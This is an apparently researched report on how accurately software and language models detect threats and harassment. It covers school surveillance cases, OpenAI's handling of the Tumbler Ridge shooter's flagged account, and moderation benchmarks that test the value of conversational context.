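The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million English text posts on Bluesky and found 33 that the platform's moderators had labelled as threats, or about one in 130,000. The true rate must be higher, since moderators don't see everything. Chen and colleagues had people read every post in their sample, and 0.12% of the Reddit posts, 0.73% of the incel forum posts and 1.56% of the Parler posts were violent. Reddit forbids violent content, while the other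 two sites moderated little. The table applies the two classifiers' error rates to each of these rates.

| Where the rate comes from | Threats per million posts | Precision of GPT-4 | Precision of Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, moderators' labels | 8 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Assumed, one in 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Reddit political forums | 1,200 | 5% | 15% |
| Incel forum | 7,300 | 26% | 51% |
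| Parler | 15,700 | 43% | 70% |

These are rough calculations, because neither classifier was run on posts from these sites and the error rates would change with the text. Most of Llama-2's alerts would be right only on the incel forum and Parler, where threats are more common. The classifier could therefore be useful on an extremist forum but nearly useless on a general social network.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of rarity by testing on equal numbers of violent and harmless posts. A simple word-based classifier was 74% accurate on their data and 82% accurate on an older set of threatening YouTube comments. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it was 68% to 72% accurate. They take this as evidence that violent language is similar across platforms, and acknowledge that balanced tests do not reflect natural conditions. If 0.8% of posts were violent, as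 in their sample, and a classifier were right 74% of the time on both kinds of post, only about 2% of the posts it flagged would be violent (its precision). The classifiers often missed threats that used coded language or historical references such as guillotines.

Threats are also rare in the data from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a competition on Wikipedia comments that ended in 2018. Of the 159,571 training comments, 478 (0.3%) are labeled "threat". The competition ranked entries by ROC AUC averaged over six kinds of toxicity, and the best entries averaged above 0.98. That average does not show how well they detected threats, and because threats are so rare, even a classifier with a high AUC could raise mostly false alarms.

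### Harmless posts that resemble threats

Newer models make fewer false alarms on ordinary posts. Chou and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bluesky's one-sentence definition of a threat and asked for a yes or no on each post. The models were right 98% to 100% of the time on posts that Bluesky's moderators and the researchers had all judged harmless. But most of the models missed many threats. The only clear exceptions were GPT-5 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b.

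A 2% false positive rate means about 20,000 false alarms per million posts, and a score that rounds to 100% can allow several thousand. This comparison was also easier than real moderation because it left out posts on which the human judges disagreed. The scores also partly reflect another system's decisions. Microsoft's Azure service, which the researchers used to access some of the models, blocked 255 of GPT-5's prompts in the threat test, and the researchers counted each block as a "yes".

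Test results can depend heavily on which harmless posts are included. When Majumdar and colleagues tested several kinds of violation together, none of their models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news outlets, universities, governments and similar organisations. But on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31, which corresponds to about 35 false alarms.

Other studies suggest that violent words in harmless settings cause many of the errors. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service flagged many news, history and educational texts for violence, as well as summaries of violent films. That category covers depictions of violence, so a flag doesn't mean that a text contains a threat, but an operator who used it to find threats would get all of those texts as alerts. *GLiGuard* (2026),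 which describes a safety classifier for chatbot requests, identifies trigger words in harmless contexts as the classifier's main source of genuine false positives. Specialised safety classifiers may help. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose models wrongly flagged an average of 33% of the harmless items on moderation benchmarks, and all four specialised classifiers did better. However, specialised classifiers can miss more violations of kinds outside their documented coverage.

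None of these studies measures how often a model mistakes a joke, song lyric, passage of fiction or quoted threat for a real threat. Two literature searches found no 2026 test that includes such non-threats, though one may exist. A good test would place the same violent sentence in a threat, a joke between friends, a lyric and a news report, and give the classifier the context needed to tell them apart. It would also need tens of thousands of ordinary posts to measure the false positive rate that matters on a large platform.

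## Threat alerts in schools and at a chatbot company

Schools and AI companies already run threat detectors on real messages, including jokes. Most have people review flagged messages before reporting them to the police. The software flags words that look violent, and the reviewers judge whether the writer might actually hurt someone. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl went to jail over a joke that passed both steps. In 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia, but the company decided not to call the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

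### How the school services work

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Associated Press). The software looks for signs of violence, self-harm, bullying and abuse.

According to MOREnet's *Gaggle Safety Management*, written for a consortium of Missouri schools, Gaggle's filters scan all incoming and outgoing email and every change to a calendar event or document. The monitoring is tied to the account, so it can continue when a pupil works at home.

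According to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, the company uses keywords, algorithms and machine learning to flag items that might be a concern. A staff member then reads each one and decides whether it is a false positive. If it seems to involve a threat, a mental health problem or harm to a pupil, a second staff member reads it in its full context and rates its severity and urgency. Under Gaggle's rubric, staff close an item that is appropriate as schoolwork, but err on the side of caution when they are uncertain.

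The rating determines whom Gaggle contacts. According to its leaflet (Gaggle, 2023), the company emails the district about "questionable content" and immediately phones the district's emergency contacts about a "possible student situation". If a situation is dangerous and Gaggle cannot reach school staff, it calls the police itself, according to Denver Christian School's *What is Gaggle*.

Gaggle argues that software alone cannot decide which messages should cause an alert, because "Hit me with the next question" should not and "My mother hit me again" should. It advertises in *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* that it is the only provider with human review of every alert. If so, some of its competitors' alerts reach schools before anyone has read them. Alerts can arrive quickly. A pupil in West Palm Beach, Florida, told Lurye that two students at her school had typed something threatening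 about a teacher and deleted it. Lightspeed Alert caught it, and they "were taken away like five minutes later".

### A joke in a school chat

In August 2023, an eighth-grader at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was messaging friends through a chat function linked to her school email, which Gaggle monitored. Earlier that day, her friends had teased her about her tanned complexion and called her "Mexican", which she is not. When one friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's".

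The message triggered the monitoring software, and officers arrested her that morning. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, told Lurye that the girl was interrogated, strip-searched and held overnight in a cell. Her parents could not talk to her until the next day, according to their lawsuit against the school system. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation, and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

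The teasing makes the message recognisable as a joke. On its own, the message names a group of victims and a day. Adding only the friend's question makes it look worse, because the message then reads as an answer about plans. Lurye does not report whether the teasing happened in the monitored chat. If it did, Gaggle's filters had already scanned it, and a reviewer who read back through the day's messages would have found it. If it happened in a corridor, software could not have detected it, but a teacher could have learned of it by asking one of the friends.

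Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blames the school system for using the product in a way the company did not intend. He told Lurye that Gaggle is meant to find early warning signs so that adults can step in before the police have to, and that he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". His point is fair as far as the arrest goes, since people made that decision. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Under such a law, a cautious alert meant as an early warning can become a police matter within hours unless someone at the school is willing to decide that the message was not a threat.

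The school district did not respond to Lurye's request for comment. Her August 2025 account does not include an outcome for the parents' lawsuit, and a search found neither the filing nor a later ruling.

Snapchat's detection software flagged a Florida girl's joke about school shootings in a private story. The company alerted the FBI, and she was arrested at school within hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1213* (2025) links to a September 2025 case in Volusia County, Florida, in which a Gaggle alert reportedly led to the arrest of a 15-year-old who said the threat was not serious.

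### A joke in an unsent email

The Marana Unified School District in Arizona monitors students with Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly, and warns them that it scans their email for objectionable content. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a high school student there, N. M., who got a bad grade in English. His mother advised him to discuss it with his teacher, so he began an email on his school laptop.

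While drafting it, he typed and deleted several jokes. He read the last one aloud to his mother: "GANG GANG GIMME A BETTER GRADE OR I SHOOT UP DA SKOOL HOMIE". He did not send or save it. Within an hour the principal phoned his mother to say that the school's technology had caught her son making a threat. His mother explained that it was a joke. The school suspended him, although he had a clean disciplinary record. The family's appeals failed, and they sued.

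The software could have had much of the context here. N. M. typed the sentence in a draft to a teacher about a grade, after other jokes that he also deleted, and never sent it. The school already held his disciplinary record. The only context the software could not have had was that he read the line aloud to his mother at home. Dunn does not identify which of the three products flagged the draft, or how much of this context it passed on.

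More context might not have prevented the suspension, because the principal had already heard the mother's explanation. Deleting a threat doesn't prove that it was a joke, because the West Palm Beach students also deleted what they wrote. A school that disciplines students for every reference to a shooting will punish N. M. even if its software interprets his message correctly.

As of September 2026 the case, *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, was before a state trial court. Dunn, who is strongly critical of the district, thinks the student's chances are good because of *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that schools have only limited authority over what students say off campus. That decision left schools some authority to act on threats against teachers and students, so the trial court may still have to decide whether a joke in a deleted draft was a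 threat.

### Counting false alarms in Lawrence, Kansas

Individual cases show how an alert can go wrong but not how often. Vendors don't publish their false alert rates, so the best public figures come from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which recorded what happened to its alerts. The Associated Press obtained the data through a public records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework.

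If almost two thirds of the 1,200 alerts were nonissues, at most a little over 400 were real concerns in the officials' judgement, so precision was at most slightly more than a third. Some of those 400 may have been minor. The officials could also have dismissed a few pupils who really were in trouble, which would make the true precision higher.

The result is more surprising because, if Gaggle followed its published procedure, at least one human reviewer had read each item before the district received the alert. The software's precision on its own must then have been even lower, unless the reviewers threw out more real concerns than false ones. The district received over 200 homework alerts, although reviewers are supposed to close appropriate schoolwork under Gaggle's rubric.

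Recall can't be calculated from the Lawrence figures because the district has no record of pupils who wrote about suicide or violence without setting off an alert. The false positive rate is also unknown, because nobody has published how many harmless emails and documents the software scanned.

The figures also do not show how well Gaggle detects threats, because they combine violence with self-harm, nudity and everything else it looks for. If 100 of the 1,200 alerts concerned threats, the overall share of nonissues could be the same whether all 100 were jokes or all 100 were genuine.

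Some of the known errors had nothing to do with violence. Gaggle flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts. The school called the students in, and those who had kept copies could show that the pictures were harmless. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, administrators could not check for themselves because they could not see the flagged images. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". District officials later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

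School officials credit the software with catching dozens of cases of imminent suicide or violence. School board member Anne Costello defended the monitoring in 2024, saying "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good". If even a few of those alerts prevented a death, many parents would accept hundreds of false alarms. But the officials' claim is hard to check, because the district has not shown which of these dangers a teacher, friend or parent would have noticed anyway.

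Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. During the case, the district switched from Gaggle to ManagedMethods, a similar product, without announcing it. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that a federal judge found the district had not acted in good faith when it took months to answer the students' records requests. She ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees. A jury trial on the main claims is scheduled for January 2027.

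### Hospitalisations in Polk County and the lack of independent tests

The school district of Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students. Over four years, Gaggle sent the district's safety program nearly 500 alerts. About one in seven led to an involuntary hospitalisation, 72 in total, under the Baker Act, a state law that allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

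A hospitalisation reflects a decision by officials, who can be wrong, so these figures don't establish a precision of about 15%. Some of the 72 may have been in no danger, and some of the other pupils may have needed help that they received in another way. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic, so a false alarm can do serious harm here too. Amy Bennett, chief of staff at Lightspeed Systems, argues that the software lets understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". Whether it does depends on how each school responds to alerts, which varies.

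A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured how accurately Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert detects threats. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, a 2025 study, analysed the websites of companies that sell such services. It notes that there are no up-to-date public data even on how many schools use them, though nine in ten secondary school teachers in one survey said that theirs did. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, a study of a related phone app for parents called MMGuardian, illustrates why the accuracy of such products is hard to check. The app has identified more than 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk, but its algorithm is proprietary and nobody has independently validated its alerts.

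EFF points out that no comprehensive or independent study has linked the school software to greater safety. It also cites research by RAND, a policy institute, as evidence that the software may do more harm than good, partly because schools short of mental health staff often pass alerts to police officers who lack the right training. Gaggle has claimed, based on its own metrics, that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt that number, but the alerts may still save some lives.

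### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had known about one of her ChatGPT accounts since June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

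OpenAI said its efforts to detect abuse had identified Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s findings, reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged management to contact the police.

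How the company reached its decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on complaints by people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended reporting it, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any role or that Chris Lehane, the executive named in the complaints, took part in the decision. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that management rejected its own reviewers' advice. No court has tested any of these claims, and OpenAI has asked for dozens of the victims' claims to be dismissed, arguing that they belong in a Canadian court.

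If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers judged the danger correctly but their managers did not listen, and a better rule would not have changed much. If OpenAI's account is complete, the reviewers applied a rule that required more evidence of planning than a future attacker had provided.

The conversations would help to decide between them, but they have never been public. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so outsiders cannot tell how far the messages resembled fiction, fantasy or preparation. The reviewers also had incomplete information. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, which they would not have learned from a ChatGPT conversation.

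After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the police had released her name. It has not disclosed what she wrote there.

### How the referral rule changed

In the letter, O'Leary promised closer contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Most importantly, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without mentioning a target, means or time in the chat. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

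She also said the work on the criteria dated from "several months" earlier, so OpenAI was probably already revising them before the shooting. The letter does not mention anyone reviewing accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria.

The school cases show a weakness in the old requirement for planning details. The Tennessee girl's joke named a target and a day, and N. M.'s named a target and a means. A checklist of such details can rate a joke as a greater threat than the messages of someone who is planning an attack but does not reveal the plan. Dropping the checklist fixes that problem but gives reviewers more discretion and less to base their decisions on.

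OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current procedure. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, because the software may not capture "intent or nuance". They can dismiss the case, escalate it to a more detailed investigation with structured criteria, or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

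That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The changes were voluntary, and Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats (The Next Web, 2026).

### Why one flag can lead to opposite errors

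Results depend heavily on the people who review the flags. Suppose ten users of a service are planning attacks. The software flags eight of them, along with 1,000 harmless users, and reviewers apply one of two rules.

| Reviewers' rule | Planners reported (of 10) | Harmless users reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only if the plan looks credible and imminent | 3 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
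| Report whenever in doubt | 7 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The software is the same in both rows. Under the strict rule, which resembles OpenAI's in 2025, reviewers don't report most of the planners the software flags. Under the cautious rule, which resembles Gaggle's advice to its staff, they report about 300 harmless people to the police or the school. Under both rules, reviewers miss the two planners the software doesn't flag. If better software flagged all ten planners and the strict reviewers still reported three in eight, they would report about four planners instead of three.

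The better rule depends on what happens after a report. If a school counsellor just has a quiet talk with the pupil, a false report does little harm and a cautious rule makes sense. It makes much less sense where a report leads to arrest. The example's figure of 1,000 harmless users is also optimistic, because real threats are so rare that a large service would probably flag far more. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the staff who read flagged chats as a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

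### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plans. It has not published the total for any earlier quarter, the number of users it reviewed or the number of referrals that led to charges. The figure therefore cannot show whether the new criteria lead to more reports of real attackers, of harmless people or of both. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not listed the statistics it will contain.

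It supported its claim with two news reports. In one, the authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators had only his side of the conversation to judge whether he was serious, although OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to read both sides.

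## Harassment in comment threads: what the surrounding conversation adds

Harassment can be even harder to detect in a single message than a threat, because the abuse may lie in the number of messages or in something only the sender and the target know. "Still thinking about you" is kind from a friend but frightening from a man the recipient has blocked five times. In a pile-on, hundreds of people may each post one mildly mocking comment that no moderator would remove on its own. A classifier can label "See you at the bus stop" harmless if nothing in its input shows that classmates beat the recipient up there last week.

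The surrounding conversation can also make an ugly message harmless, as with banter between friends. Some members of minority groups also use slurs for their own group among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of these reclaimed slurs, reports that the communities disagree about which uses are acceptable. Knowing who is speaking to whom would therefore not settle every case.

A reply that objects to abuse can seem abusive when read alone. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a news site. One commenter complained that certain people had destroyed the environment in their own country and were now coming to do the same here. Another replied by asking whether the first was "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". The reply was called toxic by 70% of the annotators who saw it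 alone, but by none of those who also saw the complaint.

### Three models on YouTube comments

*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested language models on real video comments. Muminovic downloaded 1,000 comments from each candidate video and kept only the videos where more than 20% of those comments were abusive. Four videos remained, from creators in gaming, lifestyle, food and music. A random sample of their comments produced 5,080 texts, nearly all in English, with a few in Arabic and Indonesian.

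Muminovic and a second annotator independently labelled each comment as harmful or not. Harmful meant bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults or death-related threats. They discussed the 9% of comments on which they differed until they agreed, and ended up with 1,334 harmful comments, or 26%. The paper reports a kappa of 0.83 for the independent labels, but 91% agreement with about a quarter of the comments harmful gives a kappa of about 0.77. This is still high, but the two annotators had similar linguistic and cultural backgrounds, so other readers might agree with them less.

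The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all of which now have successors. Each received one comment at a time, with a short prompt to answer 1 if the comment was harmful and 0 if it was not. The prompt did not define harm.

| Model | Harmful comments caught (of 1,334) | Harmless comments flagged (of 3,746) | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
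|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,122 | 143 | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.038 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,167 | 354 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.095 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 961 | 83 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.022 | 0.808 |

Gemini and Claude have almost the same F1 but make different errors. If a platform used them to remove comments, Claude would leave up 373 harmful comments, more than twice as many as Gemini, while Gemini would remove 354 harmless ones, more than four times as many as Claude. Switching from Claude to Gemini would catch 206 more harmful comments and remove 271 more harmless ones, so it makes sense only if the platform considers a missed harmful comment at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

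GPT-4.1 has the highest F1, but by the same arithmetic it does the least damage only if a missed harmful comment is between 0.4 and 4.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal. A platform for children might consider a missed comment worse than that and prefer Gemini.

Muminovic suggests that a platform could combine models, for example by letting Gemini flag comments and Claude check the flags. This would reduce false alarms, but the platform would remove only comments that both models flag, so it could catch at most the 961 harmful comments that Claude catches on its own. Keeping Gemini's recall would require people to check the flags instead, reading 1,521 comments to find the 1,167 harmful ones.

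Precision would be much lower on videos that attract less abuse. If 1% of comments were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 25% for Claude, 18% for GPT-4.1 and 9% for Gemini.

### What the models misread

Two annotators then reviewed 200 cases where the models and the human labels had conflicted. The models rarely made the same false alarm, with only 12 harmless comments flagged by all three. One was "Y'all are so toxic", which is rude about a group but attacks nobody in particular. GPT-4.1 and Gemini often flagged comments about mental health, even supportive ones such as "please take care of yourself". Claude's false alarms more often involved sarcasm, exaggerated criticism and memes.

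The harmful comments the three models missed often contained no hostile words. GPT-4.1 did not flag "every time I see you in the hospital I smile". Claude did not flag "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman comics. Gemini missed calls for viewers to unsubscribe en masse. All three missed mock praise and insults made with clown emojis, as expected given their weak results on sarcasm benchmarks.

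Some of the missed comments were part of a pile-on. Several urged viewers to abandon a creator or ignore him until he "cracks again", and in several cases they appeared among other taunts. Muminovic recommends that moderation systems track conversation history and repeated targeting. The benchmark can't show how much this would help, because it presents each comment on its own.

### Showing annotators the previous comment

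Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how much context affects people's judgments of comments. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages to two groups of crowd workers, with three people in each group judging each comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment it answered and the title of the discussion. The following table is calculated from the totals they report.

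| | Toxic to the group with context | Not toxic to the group with context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic to the group without context | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic to the group without context | 9 | 230 |

The label changed for 13 comments, which is 5.2% of the total but most of the 20 that at least one group found toxic. The group with context found 16 comments toxic, and the group without it labeled nine of those non-toxic. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels of the group without context would have a recall of only 44% against the other group's labels. Some of the 13 changes are probably ordinary disagreement, since any two groups of three people will differ on some comments. The experiment had no second group that saw the comments without context, so it's not possible to tell how many.

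Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tried showing workers all the preceding comments, but the workers then tended to ignore the context completely. Even when the researchers showed only one previous comment, they asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply, to make sure the workers had read it.

The researchers then tested whether context helps classifiers. Workers labelled 10,000 comments with context and another 10,000 without it. The researchers trained several classifiers with and without the previous comment as input, and scored them all against labels from workers who had seen the context. Context did not consistently improve the results. Perspective's ROC AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when they joined the previous comment to the reply, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a real gain, because only 1.5% of the comments were toxic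 and each test set contained about 30 toxic comments.

A year later, Xenos and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, ran a larger comparison on 10,000 posts from Civil Comments. The original annotators had judged each post without seeing the one before it. Five new annotators judged each post with the previous one in view. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of posts, nearly the same share as in 2020.

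On Wikipedia, context changed more labels from harmless to toxic than from toxic to harmless. On the news sites, however, the share of annotators who called a post toxic fell with context for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6%. Xenos and colleagues call this consistent with the 2020 paper's finding, but that paper reports the opposite. The effect of context may differ between arguments on Wikipedia and on news sites. The two sets of labels for the news posts also came from different people at different times, so context may not explain the whole change.

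Xenos and colleagues also suggest why context had not improved the classifiers. They measured how much the share of "toxic" votes changed when annotators saw the previous post. On posts where it changed by at least 20 percentage points, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' votes when it was also given the previous post. This benefit disappeared across all 10,000 posts, because the votes on two thirds of them had not changed at all. An average score on random comments is therefore a poor test of whether a classifier can use the surrounding conversation.

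Other studies differ on how much context helps. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) summarises experiments in which generic extra context made little difference or made classifiers worse. In other experiments, article titles, usernames or earlier comments raised F1 by two to six points.

### Models that read the whole thread

The classifiers of 2020 and 2021 were simple by current standards, and a language model should make better use of a conversation. To build *ToxiREX*, Schouten and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Reddit posts with a run of replies, typically about five comments long. Its F1 for toxicity, averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments and weighted by how common each is, was 0.74 in English and 0.77 on average over six languages. Random guessing that matched the proportion of toxic comments scored 0.52 and 0.50.

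GPT-4o did worse at explaining what was toxic. On the 47 toxic English comments whose labels the annotators had compared in detail, its structured description matched at least one annotator's in 23 cases. In 10 it described something different, although its free-text explanations often still agreed with an annotator's, so the structured format was part of the problem. In the other 14 it found no toxic implication. It was also hardly better than guessing at identifying counter-speech, an argued reply to the previous comment, scoring 0.95 in English against 0.94 for guessing. Filters that remove such replies silence people objecting to abuse.

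GPT-4o had also selected the threads, which may have made its test easier. Schouten and colleagues did not test it without the thread, so their results don't show how much the thread helped.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reproduces results from PluRule, a benchmark of Reddit moderation. PluRule pairs a comment that broke a community's rule with one from the same discussion that did not. The model has to name the broken rule or answer that there is none, so a program that always gives the second answer scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment and 57.7% when it also saw the discussion, the original submission, images and information about the user. The added context removed only about 6% of its errors.

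PluRule covers rules about spoilers and advertising as well as abuse, so it doesn't measure harassment alone. With full context, GPT-5.2 was right on 69% of comments in the civility category, its best result on any kind of rule, and 53% in the hate speech category.

Context should help most in private messages, where the conversation contains most of the relationship. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) uses 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. Two annotators labelled each of 14,604 messages after reading the ten messages before it. They agreed on 97.2% of the messages, but their kappa was only 0.112. If both marked the same number of messages as harassment, they agreed on only about one in 15 of the messages that either of them marked. After a third person settled the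 disagreements, 41 of the 7,528 messages sent to the donors counted as harassment.

These annotators had far more context than the Wikipedia workers but still disagreed. In early tests, a single call to a language model flagged too many jokes, slang and emotional exchanges, so the researchers added a second stage. Their final system reads the 50 preceding messages and outperformed two older toxicity classifiers. With 41 positive cases, however, a handful of messages could change its score considerably.

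### Rules and past decisions as context

A platform can also give a model its earlier decisions on similar posts. In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested this kind of context with two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, which take instructions in plain language but return a choice or a probability instead of text.

One of their five benchmarks uses the Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled. The collection contains random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, and 1,000 "near-moderated" posts, which closely resembled moderated ones but which Bluesky had left alone. The researchers judged 34.6% of the near-moderated posts to be violations. The table compares F1 scores from Majumdar and colleagues, with the full policy in the prompt, to the score of a program that flags everything.

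| Posts | Violations | Flags everything | Bluesky's own system | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Already moderated | 83.7% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Flagging every post does nearly as well as the models on the already moderated posts. The near-moderated posts are a better test because they include many harmless posts that look like violations. Bluesky's system scores zero on them because of how that set was built.

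Mazzoni and Failla pooled these posts with the posts from verified organisations, replaced the images with written descriptions, and removed duplicates, which left 3,689. They ran each model on every post twice, once with the post alone and once with the five most similar posts and the decisions on them. They did the same with two older collections of offensive posts, OLID and HateXplain.

| Posts | Model | Accuracy, post alone | Accuracy, with past decisions | ROC AUC, post alone | ROC AUC, with past decisions |
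|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | Jev | 84.4% | 87.4% | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| Bluesky | Laya | 62.2% | 50.5% | 0.658 | 0.723 |
| OLID | Jev | 69.7% | 74.0% | 0.789 | 0.816 |
| OLID | Laya | 74.5% | 52.9% | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| HateXplain | Jev | 56.3% | 63.3% | 0.749 | 0.755 |
| HateXplain | Laya | 56.1% | 43.3% | 0.604 | 0.515 |

Adding past decisions on similar posts helped Jev on all three collections but hurt Laya. On OLID, Laya labeled 34% of posts offensive without them and 74% with them. With them, it labeled 97% of HateXplain posts offensive, and its AUC fell almost to the level of guessing. Its F1 on HateXplain still rose from 0.573 to 0.593, about the score for flagging every post, so an operator who looked only at F1 would wrongly conclude that the past decisions had helped.

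The quality of the past decisions also matters, because a platform that used its own moderation history as examples would include its mistakes, such as the harmless posts that Bluesky had moderated.

### What a platform can collect and afford

Even a model that used context well would need someone to supply it. A platform holds the thread, the participants' earlier posts and any reports about them, but it has no record of what happened offline. It also can't read private messages that it encrypts end to end, and reading the others reduces users' privacy. Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues obtained consent, ran software to remove names and locations, and kept the data on servers that meet American health-privacy rules. People other than the donors had written more than half of the labelled messages, so a donor's consent also exposed the words of friends and classmates. A platform that screened every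 conversation would expose all its users' messages to find a few harassing ones in every thousand.

Longer inputs also cost more. Majumdar and colleagues spent up to $49 running Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 Bluesky posts, or about 1.2 cents per post. Bluesky carried about 3.7 million posts a day during their data collection, so checking every post at that price would cost around $45,000 a day. Giving the commercial models past decisions instead of the written policy roughly tripled the cost and time, and Gemini's best F1 on random posts was 0.59, compared with 0.60 using the policy.

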